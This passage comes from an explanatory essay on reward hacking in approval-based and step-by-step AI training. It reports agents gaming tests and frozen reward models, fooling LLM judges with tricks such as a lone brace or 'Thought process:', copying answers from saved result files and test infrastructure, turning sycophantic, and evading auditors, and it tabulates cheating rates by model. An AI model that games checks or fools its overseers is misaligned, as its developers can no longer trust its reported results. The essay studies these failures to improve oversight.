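Restarting the task, which worked well against loops in the maze, would not generally stop tampering. In the earlier programming illustration, the ordinary agent earned 1.1 per problem with trivial tests and 0.7 with thorough ones. If a new problem follows each solution, the agent can cheat again. Camera Dropbox is less clear, because the hack earns reward partly by preventing the episode from ending, as a positive circuit does. If the grid reset whenever the agent finished, the intended behaviour would earn about 0.16 per step and the hack 0.09. Restarting might remove the incentive to tamper in this case, but only because blocking the camera takes so long. If the agent could block the camera permanently, so that it stayed blocked after each reset, the incentive would return.

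### Fading the future or cutting it off

A discount factor of γ = 0 is equivalent to a one-step horizon, so TAMER and the basic form of MONA do not differ in this respect. Discounting and fixed horizons differ when a designer wants a compromise between myopic and long-term optimization, because only a fixed horizon ignores all reward after a set number of steps.

Neither discounting nor a fixed horizon has a clear advantage against loops. In the earlier example, the robot could walk in a circle for a reward of 0.5 per step or take a path worth 15. The circle becomes the better choice once γ rises just above 0.96 or, with no discount, once the fixed horizon exceeds 30 steps. A designer can stay below either limit, but has to know roughly how generous the trainer will be.

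A fixed horizon is safer than a discount against a large reward that comes late. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its value, so a hack worth 1,000 at that distance counts for about 5, as much as walking in the circle forever. A horizon of 20 steps would give the hack no direct credit, however large its reward. The difference matters most if the agent could overwrite its own score, because the reward might then have no natural limit. Designers who use a discount could reduce the danger by capping the reward.

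### Judging before or after the outcome

MONA's overseer must judge an action without seeing what it leads to, whereas live trainers had seen at least the start of what followed by the time they responded. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an event and a person's response at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, during which their TurtleBot could take 6 to 24 more actions. In the maze, where each move lasted 0.8 seconds, a trainer could usually see which way the robot had gone before pressing a key.

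Strictly speaking, this feedback would break MONA's rule, but what matters is how much the agent can influence the judge before the judgment, not how many seconds pass. A maze robot cannot fake its position on the screen, while a software agent might send several messages or change a file in the same fraction of a second. In Shah's restaurant-booking example, the overseer could see the page that a click opened, which is closer to watching the maze robot take one step.

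Delayed feedback can recreate a reward loop even if the agent does not plan ahead. Suppose a TurtleBot trainer gives −1 when the robot turns the wrong way and then, seconds later, +4 when it recovers and reaches the cylinder. With the long trace that MacGlashan's group used for +4, nearly all of that praise also goes to the wrong turn, for a total of almost +3. If this kept happening, the robot could learn to make a mistake and then correct it, even though the trainer judged both actions as a MONA overseer should.

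Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and co-authors to reduce flattery by showing overseers the simulated results of an AI system's advice, since a pleasing answer may look much worse once its consequences are visible. This helps with flattery, which is a single-step hack, but approval based on outcomes can bring back multi-step hacks, as it did when a frozen model's loan decisions supplied the approval. Farquhar and colleagues would therefore rather have overseers judge before seeing outcomes and use other methods against flattery. They expect this to be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities.

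### The part of the analogy that holds

Reward loops and multi-step reward hacks are analogous in how training assigns credit. Both become attractive to an agent when an early action gets credit for later feedback. A one-step horizon removes that credit, as long as the judgments themselves do not restore it. The Mountain Car experiment is good evidence for this mechanism, and it used feedback from real people, which MONA's experiments did not. It provides little evidence about tampering, because Knox and Stone had converted each trainer's feedback into a fixed model that the car could not affect.

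Reward loops and multi-step reward hacks differ in what is wrong with the feedback. TAMER's designers could have dealt with loops by interpreting praise differently, but a blocked camera's footage doesn't show the missing box, however it is interpreted. An experiment could test this difference by keeping a long horizon and converting the feedback into potential-based bonuses. If the theorem is a good guide, agents would stop going in circles for praise but would still block the camera.

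## Replacing the live trainer with a learned judge

Knox and Stone could vary the horizon in Mountain Car only because models had replaced the live trainers. At the speed the trainers had watched, an agent that never reached the top would have needed almost 67 hours of a trainer's attention. Modern agents train for far longer, so an approval-trained agent needs a learned judge for most of its training. The judge has to stay accurate while training pushes the agent towards whatever the judge rates highly.

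### What a person can keep up with

Trainers take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond, and the TurtleBot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained acted every 33 milliseconds, so the software has to estimate which recent actions the trainer meant a key press to judge. Slowing the agent down makes this easier but is rarely practical outside a simulation.

Trainers also give less feedback as a session goes on. This does no harm if the agent has learned the behaviour and keeps it, but if the agent changes later, there may be nobody to correct it. Cobot's researchers reported problems with dwindling feedback to the chat-room program.

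The biggest drawback of live training is that each agent needs its own trainer. Standard algorithms practise an Atari game for 50 to 100 million steps. At 20 steps a second, a person would have to watch for at least 29 days without a break.

TAMER already trains a model to predict the trainer's approval, and the agent can keep using it after the trainer leaves. COACH has no such model, so its agent stops learning when the feedback stops.

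### Deep TAMER

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's hand-chosen features with a neural network that takes the screen image as input. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player chooses where to stand, releases the ball and can spin it once on its way to the pins. The highest possible score is 270.

The first part of the network compresses the two latest screens from 51,200 numbers to 100. It was trained before anyone gave feedback, by reconstructing screens from random play, and then stayed fixed. The second part is much smaller, with two layers of 16 units, and learns from the trainer's feedback to turn the 100 numbers into a predicted rating for each of the four possible actions. As in TAMER, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

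For each action that a key press might refer to, training reduces this error:

error = (probability that the press was about this action) × (predicted rating − actual rating)²

The original TAMER compares each press with a weighted sum of its predictions for all recent actions. Deep TAMER compares the press with its prediction for each action separately, which Warnell's team thought was closer to what trainers mean.

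The program also stores every feedback signal together with the actions it might refer to, and every 10 steps it learns again from a random sample of the stored signals. Trainers typically gave a signal about every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network made about 4 updates from new feedback and 10 from stored feedback. A 15-minute session produced roughly 1,000 signals.

Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed the trainers' own scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did. The original TAMER, with nine trainers and the same screens, did not learn to play usefully. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms also failed in 15 minutes, and published agents that had trained for days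 scored only 35 to 70.

So a neural network can learn a person's judgments quickly enough to be useful, at least in one game. The result is weaker evidence about foresight, because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, usually 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin. The program therefore spread each signal over nearly 4 seconds of play, or about 75 actions. The predictor learned which actions come before a good result, and the trainers did not have to foresee anything. This outcome-dependent approval was harmless here because a bowling agent cannot fake the number of fallen pins.

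### Deep COACH

Two years later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduced Deep COACH, a neural-network version of COACH. Deep COACH also starts with a fixed network that compresses the screen into 100 numbers, this one trained on 10,000 images from the game Minecraft. The second part has at most two layers of 30 units and outputs the probability of each action instead of a predicted rating, so Deep COACH still has no model of the trainer.

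The program stores feedback in windows of up to ten actions, each ending with the action that the trainer judged, and updates the policy from 16 randomly chosen windows at a time. Within a window, the action one step before the judged one gets 35% as much credit, and the action three steps before gets about 4%. The horizon is therefore only a few steps, whereas on the TurtleBot, feedback of +4 could credit actions taken minutes earlier. Another part of the update keeps the probabilities of the actions close together, so a few key presses can change which action the agent prefers.

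Two of the researchers trained the agents, using fewer than 100 signals and 10 to 15 minutes per task. They slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react. In the first task, the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER learned to reach it consistently within a few attempts, but a simpler version of COACH did not.

The second task was to walk clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned this, with occasional lapses that it usually corrected. Deep TAMER stopped frequently and sometimes forgot the behaviour for good. It could also get stuck turning left and right, even with γ = 0, because successive key presses covered overlapping periods and it credited feedback to turns the trainer hadn't meant. The experiment used expert trainers and only three runs of each method on this task.

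Stored feedback has a further weakness if the COACH researchers are right that trainers judge an action relative to how well the agent currently performs. A trainer may rightly praise a middling action while the agent is bad, but that praise stays in memory after the agent has improved and the action no longer deserves it. Deep COACH adjusts for changes in how likely the agent is to take the action, but not for changes in how the trainer would judge it.

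### From a live predictor to a frozen one

A trainer who is still watching can correct Deep TAMER's predictor almost at once. The agent chooses the action the predictor rates highest, so if the predictor overrates an action enough to rank it first, the agent takes it. The trainer sees this and presses the key for blame, and the prediction falls. The trainer doesn't have to search for the predictor's worst overestimates, but can correct only the mistakes they can see.

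Once a learned judge is frozen, the trainer can no longer correct it when the agent exploits its errors. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a reward model for an Atari game, froze the best version and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The predicted score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Leike's team recommended collecting feedback throughout training so that a user could spot such behaviour and correct the model. The reward model in this experiment was meant to score what happened in the game, while the agent looked ahead by maximizing predicted reward over a long horizon.

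Developers of language models often fit a reward model to a batch of human comparisons and then keep it fixed while the language model trains. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured the effect on three models. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After ordinary training | After training with an auditor |
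|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Coding answers that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Average length of a summary, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Coding problems solved on separate tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

The sycophancy test checks whether a model keeps to a correct answer when the user disagrees. Ordinary training made the model much worse at this and much more likely to cheat on coding tests. The model also solved more problems on separate tests, so someone who looked only at the last row would think training had gone well.

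The auditor is a second learned judge. To build it, the team trained one copy of the language model to get high scores from the frozen reward model without the auditor noticing. Meanwhile the auditor learned to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. In later training, the auditor reduced the reward for suspicious answers:

adjusted reward = reward × (auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)ᵏ

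A larger k makes the penalty harsher. The team also tried retraining the reward model on the exploits the first copy had found, but this was less effective, leaving sycophancy at 43.1% and cheating at 32.3%. The team froze the auditor during the later training. It had faced an opponent that was trying to evade it, which was good preparation, but nobody corrected it if the new model found a different exploit.

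Refitting the judge regularly would help, but Wang and colleagues warn that it may not be enough. As a judge and an agent adapt to each other, they can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. A live trainer also has blind spots, but they do not come from the agent's training data.

### Judges that follow written instructions

A developer can also skip the human feedback and ask a language model to judge the agent from written instructions. There are then no key presses from a trainer to show that the judge has drifted, so the developer has to notice any shift in the agent's behaviour and change the instructions, add a rule or choose another judge.

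Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied how agents learn to exploit such judges. They trained a small language model on maths problems, using a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The team listed 14 such tricks and wanted to predict which the model would learn first.

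They predicted it with a simple product:

exposure = (how often the model writes the trick) × (how often the judge accepts it)

If the model writes a lone brace in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 63% of the time, a training step with 256 answers rewards the trick about 6 times. The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, and in all 12 the first trick it learned was the one with the highest exposure. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs.

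None of the 12 runs on easy problems led to exploitation, probably because training scores each answer relative to others for the same problem. In a group of eight, a trick that the judge accepts scores about +2.5 if every other answer fails, but only about +0.5 if five others also pass. Training therefore rewards tricks more when problems are hard, which is a concern for anyone hoping to use a judge on tasks too difficult to check in other ways.

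A more accurate judge was sometimes easier to exploit. One judge was right about the model's answers 97.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the model that judge was built from. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, and the less accurate one did so on 13%. On hard problems, the trained model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. Average accuracy depends on the answers a model usually gives, so a judge with high average accuracy can still be wrong about rare answers, which training can make common.

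The team had to add examples of the tricks to the model's preliminary training data. The untrained model produced the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and without the added examples, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The examples made up about a quarter of the preliminary data in the main experiment and only 3% to 3.8% in six further runs, in all of which the model learned a trick. The results are therefore good evidence about which flaw a model will find, but not about how often it would find one without such examples.

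Newer judges resisted most of these tricks, but the exceptions were hard to predict. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each one on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly everything except the lone brace, which it accepted on 84.7% of problems. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that blocked the first trick the model had learned, the model learned another, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 training steps later.

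A judge's instructions can also overfit the examples a developer checked. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes tuning a judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects. With the same instructions, agreement fell to 51.9% on the full set of 54. In the same paper, a change with no real content raised a self-improving agent's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% because it matched phrasing that the judge rewarded.

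Another agent in that work found saved result files and copied the expected answer from them. A judge who saw each step might have objected when the agent opened the files, but one who saw only the final answer would have found it correct. So even when the judge is a model, it still matters whether it judges actions or results.

Models that understand images can take the trainer's place in visual tasks. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) trains an agent from a single written instruction. A vision-language model compares situations the agent has reached and picks the one closer to completing the task. Its choices are unreliable, so the program combines them into a rating for each situation, much as a chess rating combines the results of many games. One wrong comparison changes a rating only a little, and later comparisons can correct it.

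This protects against scattered mistakes, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will rate the wrong situation highly. *GoalLadder* also scores results, since it judges the situations an agent reaches. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses ratings from a vision-language model, which is closer in form to the older work, and cites both TAMER and COACH.

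### Judging an agent step by step

A judge for a MONA agent has to rate how promising an action is before its results are known. Researchers have built judges like this for language-model agents, mainly to improve performance. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out that most actions by such agents are not simply right or wrong. For example, an agent may have to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there, and clicking the wrong link may do no harm if the agent can go back.

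Their judge scores an action's promise, which is the action value Q, here the expected success of the whole task after the action. They also want it to track progress:

progress = (promise after this action) − (promise after the previous action)

If promise rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the action has made progress of 0.2. In tasks where reward comes only at the end and actions have predictable effects, progress equals the advantage. One network learns to predict promise, with an extra penalty for errors in the predicted change from one step to the next.

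Xi's team tested the judge by letting it guide an agent's choices. At each step the agent proposed several actions, and the program kept the ones the judge scored highest. The table gives the success rates on WebShop, a simulated online shop, when the program kept two options and tried two continuations of each, and when it kept eight and tried eight continuations of each.

| Agent and judge | Two by two | Eight by eight |
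|---|---|---|
| Smaller agent, judge of final outcomes | 19.5% | 8.0% |
| Smaller agent, AgentPRM | 30.5% | 62.5% |
| Larger agent, judge of final outcomes | 51.0% | 57.0% |
| Larger agent, AgentPRM | 61.0% | 76.0% |

With the smaller agent, the outcome judge became less useful as the search widened, perhaps because a wider search found more bad options that the judge overrated. Results with AgentPRM improved with more search. The tests used 100 shopping tasks of at most six rounds, so they show little about how well the judge would work on long tasks. The team also used AgentPRM as a reward in reinforcement learning on two other tasks, where it led to steadier improvement than the other judges did.

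For safety, what the judge is trained on matters as much as what it scores. AgentPRM learned to estimate promise from the rewards that agents eventually received, rather than from human forecasts. Suppose someone trained a similar judge on Camera Dropbox agents that block the camera. In the earlier illustration, the hack returned 1.80 and the intended behaviour 0.94, so the judge would learn to rate moving a box in front of the camera as very promising. A new agent with γ = 0 would then take the first step of the hack, because the judge's score for that step would reflect the later reward.

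Although the judge would be making a forecast, as MONA requires, and would never see the outcome of the action it was rating, the long horizon would still return. Developers could avoid this by training the judge on people's forecasts or by removing hacked runs from the data, but they can only remove the hacks they recognize.

Human forecasts are expensive for these tasks. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) observes that building a judge is least feasible for the agents that most need step-by-step evaluation. It proposes scoring each step by comparing a model that has been through reinforcement learning with a reference version of it. The method needs no separate judge and did better than existing methods at tasks such as choosing among attempts and finding where an agent went wrong. But the scores depend on what the earlier training rewarded, so they would probably favour a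 hack if that training taught one.

### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

The most direct test of a learned judge in MONA is *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a March 2026 study by the independent researcher Nathan Heath. Heath replaced the exact approval of the original experiments with two simple classifiers, which looked at the time, the agent's situation and its action. One estimated the probability that the agent was on its way to doing the task as intended, and the other the probability that it was on its way to hacking:

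approval = P(intended behaviour) − P(hack)

An action with estimates of 0.7 and 0.1 would therefore get an approval of 0.6. The classifiers learned from 512 or 2,048 examples. Some versions also adjusted the estimates so that, for instance, events given a probability of 70% happened about 70% of the time. Nobody corrected the classifiers once the agent began training.

| | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
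|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

With the best learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It seems to have usually run out of time, since its average true return was −0.363 and an agent that pushed nothing into the hole for all 50 steps would get −0.50.

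This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Blocking the camera and moving two boxes is harder than moving one box, and an agent that can rarely do the easier task is unlikely to discover the harder one. Heath acknowledges this and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour.

The result is equally weak evidence that learned approval makes agents incompetent. Heath's runs lasted from 768 to 3,072 steps, while the figures in the first two rows come from the MONA team's released data. Training with the best learned judge lasted 1,536 steps, about 650 times fewer than training with exact approval. Most settings had a single run, and Heath also changed the agent's network and other parts of the software. Training with exact approval for 1,536 steps would show how much of the gap comes from the judge, and training with learned approval for a million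 steps would show whether the hacking returns.

Training the second classifier also requires knowing which runs were hacks, and the people training a real judge might not know this. Hacks are easy to identify in a grid world with one familiar trick, but MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody has noticed.

### Why a one-step agent can still fool its judge

A short horizon does nothing to correct the judge's opinion of the action itself. With γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the highest score, and:

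score = (what the action is really worth) + (the judge's error)

An agent can raise its score by finding better actions or by finding actions that the judge overrates, and training does not distinguish between the two.

The second route becomes easier when there are more actions to choose from, as Ryan Carey's objection to approval-directed agents implied. Suppose all the actions are equally good and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed. The table shows how much the judge overrates the action it rates highest, on average, in standard deviations of its error.

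| Actions to choose from | Overrating of the top-rated action |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

A Tetris agent is near the top of the table, and a language model choosing among possible paragraphs would be far below the last row. Real errors are not independent, and a model does not compare every possible paragraph. But the exposure formula leads to the same conclusion, because a trick becomes more common if the model sometimes writes it and the judge accepts it. The formula does not include the length of the horizon. In the maths experiments, each answer was a complete episode, so shortening the horizon would not have removed any later reward.

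Judging every step can even add opportunities for error. A 50-step task with approval at each step requires 50 judgments instead of one, and the agent can learn the wrong behavior from an error in any of them. Smaller steps are usually easier to judge, which should make the errors smaller, but nobody has measured whether this makes up for the larger number of judgments.

A short horizon removes the reward for preparing to fool the judge. An agent with a long horizon could gain by steering towards situations the judge has never seen, where the judge's scores are least reliable. If developers refit the judge during training, the agent could also gain by producing examples that make the next version more lenient. With γ = 0, the higher scores that follow don't reinforce either kind of preparation, so the agent is rewarded for preparing only if the judge has learned to approve of the preparation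 itself.

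## Long tasks and agents more capable than their overseers

A learned judge learns its standards from a person's ratings, so that person must be able to tell a good step from a bad one. This was easy in the live experiments. Kermitbot's maze had 30 cells, and the best route took 19 moves, or about 15 seconds at the robot's speed. If the robot could move in at most four directions from each cell, 120 ratings would cover every possible move. The TurtleBot learned each behaviour in under two minutes.

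By late 2026, companies were giving AI agents work that would occupy a person for hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its researchers use agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the results. In October, agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the same months, so part of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

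Benchmarks suggest that agents can handle even longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task would take a person and checks whether a model can finish it. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November update found the best models could finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than a benchmark. At a success rate of 80%, the task lengths projected from METR's results were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Even the lower estimates are daunting for an overseer, because a three-hour task is about 700 times as long as the walk through the maze.

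### What counts as a step

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that could change what it does next. In the maze, a step was one move. For an agent that writes software, it is usually one command and its output.

The agent therefore has some control over the size of its steps. If it runs ten commands and reads the output each time, it takes ten steps, but if it puts the same commands into a script, it takes one. An agent that starts a script and leaves it to run overnight takes a single, very large step. Farquhar's team suspects that several short steps are harder to evaluate than one step of the same total length, because each response opens up new branches, but it also considers very long single steps very hard to evaluate.

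Small steps are hard to evaluate one at a time. Suppose a task takes 300 commands, success is worth 1, and the expected value rises from 0 to 1 along the way. The average command then adds about 0.003. An overseer whose ratings vary by 0.05 from one moment to the next would have to average over a great many attempts to detect a contribution that small. In practice a few commands decide the outcome, but an overseer can identify them in advance only by understanding the whole task.

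A large step can hide a complete hack. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from files belonging to the test's own infrastructure. If every command is a step, an overseer can see the agent open the file and give that command a low rating, and under MONA the later success adds no credit. If the whole attempt is one step, the agent gets credit for opening the file and submitting the flag together. Step size therefore determines whether this cheat is a multi-step or a single-step hack, although γ is 0 in both cases.

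### A budget for judging steps

The cost of approval also depends on the size of each step. Suppose developers train an agent on 1,000 three-hour tasks, with eight attempts per task and 300 commands per attempt, and pay experts $60 an hour to rate the steps. The minutes per judgment are guesses, based on the assumption that larger steps take longer to judge but that experts save time by reading related commands together.

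| Size of a step | Steps per attempt | Minutes per judgment | Hours per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost of all 8,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One command | 300 | 1 | 5 | $300 | $2.4 million |
| Ten commands | 30 | 5 | 2.5 | $150 | $1.2 million |
| The whole task | 1 | 45 | 0.75 | $45 | $360,000 |

Judging every command would take an expert longer than doing the task by hand. A step whose purpose is unclear may take more than a minute to judge, because the expert has to remember the earlier steps and imagine what might come next.

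Data from physics show roughly how much there is to read. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. With web search, GPT-6-Astra produced about 18,000 tokens of output per problem and Claude Opus 5.5 about 143,000. At three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, Astra's output for one problem would take about an hour to read and Opus's more than seven hours, and few people read physics that fast. Astra's work cost about $2.33 per problem. Paying the expert in the example for an hour would cost about 25 times as much.

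Developers could have experts rate a sample of commands and train a model to predict the other ratings. Rating 1% of the single commands in the example would take 24,000 judgments, or 400 hours of work, and cost $24,000. This is affordable, but the other 99% of the ratings would contain the model's errors.

Watching agents live after training would be harder still. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents at once. With one overseer per agent, as in the old experiments, the average researcher would need nearly six overseers working eight-hour days. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers a field report in which OpenAI and academic partners found a milder version of the same problem. When agents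 updated old scientific programs, much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results.

### Doing, checking and foreseeing

A larger budget can pay for more human judgments, but it does not make them correct. TAMER and COACH trainers mostly knew the right behaviour before they began, but the overseer of a more capable agent may be unable to do the task, judge a finished result, or judge a step before seeing its consequences.

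An overseer's inability to do the task matters least, because people can often check work they could not have produced. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. The team selected problems whose proposed solutions allow comparatively clear checks, and judged that GPT-6-Astra solved 14.0% of them on average. Researchers can thus grade an agent on questions nobody has answered, at least if they choose questions whose answers can be checked.

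A finished result is harder to judge when the only check is an expert's own answer. *TheoPhysEval* used problems of this kind. In one, the agent had to adapt a calculation from five dimensions to four. An author of the original paper needed about a day, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several. Every problem had a numerical answer, so grading was simple as long as the number was right.

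The team at first thought Astra had gotten several problems wrong, but when it consulted the experts, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Once these were corrected, Astra's answers to all of these problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. If the team had rewarded Astra for matching the original answers, training would have penalized correct work and taught the agent to reproduce the experts' mistakes.

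Disagreement with the expert also becomes a less reliable sign that the agent is wrong as agents improve. Suppose an expert gets 3 of 50 problems wrong, and the agent never gets those same problems wrong. If the agent gets 20 others wrong, the two disagree on 23 problems, and the expert is right on 20 of them. If the agent gets only 1 wrong, they disagree on 4, and the expert is right on 1. An overseer who always sides with the expert wrongly faults the agent on 3 problems in both cases, but with the better agent those 3 are most of the disagreements.

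The agent's remaining mistakes also become harder to see. On the problem about dimensions, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas that hold only in five dimensions, which an expert would have noticed at once. Opus made fewer and subtler errors. On one problem, it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data given in the question. An overseer would have been right to approve of looking up the paper, but could easily have missed that Opus copied the wrong data from it.

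Judging a step in advance is usually the hardest of the three, because the overseer has to predict both where the step leads and how good that result would be. The Go experts who misjudged AlphaGo's surprising move could appreciate it once the game was over. But sometimes a step is easier to judge than its result. GLM made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error spread through the later answers. Someone checking the algebra line by line could have caught it immediately, while someone who saw only the wrong final numbers would have known only that something had failed. Opening a file that contains the answer is also suspicious when it happens, but the correct answer that follows looks fine.

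A step is hard to judge when its value depends on what comes later, as with an unfamiliar method or an odd choice of experiment, because the overseer needs foresight. There is little evidence on how well people do this for agents more capable than they are. *TheoPhysEval* graded only final answers. A useful extension would show experts an agent's partial work, ask them how likely the agent was to succeed, and compare their forecasts with the results. If the forecasts were worse for Astra than for the weaker agents, the gap in ability would be causing the harm that critics of approval expect.

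### Strengthening the overseer

Supporters of approval-based training answer, as Christiano did, that the overseer can become stronger along with the agent. Farquhar and colleagues add that training can use ratings that arrive much too late for live feedback, such as those from a whole research project. This solves the problem of time, but the ratings would still be expensive. At $60 an hour, investigating each of the 24,000 sampled commands for eight hours would cost about $11.5 million.

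Farquhar's team compares the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Research on better oversight aims to widen that area, while MONA is meant to keep the agent inside it. If this works, a weak overseer will make the agent less useful before making it dangerous, because a strategy the overseer cannot follow earns no extra approval. But the overseer has to withhold approval from impressive steps that make no sense to them. That may be difficult for someone who has seen the agent be right 49 times out of 50, and after several corrections like those in *TheoPhysEval*, it would be reasonable to start trusting the agent instead.

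The physics study also contains accidental evidence that agents can help their overseers. The experts found their mistakes because an agent disagreed with them, and they could tell who was right once they looked again. This is what supporters hope for, but the problems each had a single correct numerical answer, and Astra had no reason to mislead anyone.

Mathematics provides another encouraging case, but also a warning. OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. People found the flaws in the finished work quickly, but only after OpenAI had judged the manuscripts good enough to release. An overseer approving each step as the model took it would presumably have approved the wrong sign too.

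Models seem to be worse at judging open-ended work than at solving problems with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's researchers also criticized their agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI. An assistant with these weaknesses would help an overseer least with the decisions that most need approval, such as whether a line of research is worth pursuing. METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, which is itself a problem for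 overseers.

Experiments that compare feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes are good evidence that feedback on steps is useful, but they do not show that an overseer could supply it from understanding alone. AgentPRM, the 2025 judge that guided shopping agents step by step, had learned its ratings from outcomes, and ProCredit, in 2026, drew its rewards for each turn from automatic checks.

The overseer in MONA's language-model experiments judged in advance, but it was a copy of the model that became the agent, and the tasks had only two steps. The experiments therefore did not test a large gap in ability or a long task. The auditor that reduced sycophancy and cheating in Beigi's experiments was also a form of assisted oversight, but it corrected scores for complete answers.

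### Where results can be checked

Critics of approval reply, as Ngo did with AlphaGo, that outcome rewards work better wherever someone can check the result. A program can run a test or compare a number millions of times for almost nothing. Newsroom America attributes reinforcement learning's gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of checking, and notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. An overseer's forecasts would have to be extremely good to compete with a reliable test.

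The argument is strong for the calculations in *TheoPhysEval*, but weaker for the research around them. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a calculation with a checkable answer only late in a project, after choosing a theory, finding a good question about it and turning that question into a calculation. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler and equally interesting problem when the first is too hard, and the new problems they suggest dwell on details that people find dull. There is no quick test for such choices, so outcome rewards lose much of their advantage, though the overseer's judgment also becomes more doubtful.

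A check on the result may also be less reliable than it looks. Wang and colleagues observe that a check of the final answer gives the same score to an agent that reasoned its way to it and one that guessed and invented the reasoning afterwards. Training with such checks can therefore encourage guessing, made-up reasoning and misuse of tools, even if the check is always right about the answer.

Kouremetis measured how far the pass rate can exceed the rate of honest solutions. Without special instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the cybersecurity tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they honestly solved only 26.1% of the tasks. Passing did not distinguish honest solutions from cheating, so someone had to review the 1,518 attempts individually. This was step-level review, although it was done afterwards with full knowledge of the result.

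### How often current agents cheat

The company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines some of these figures with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

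| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

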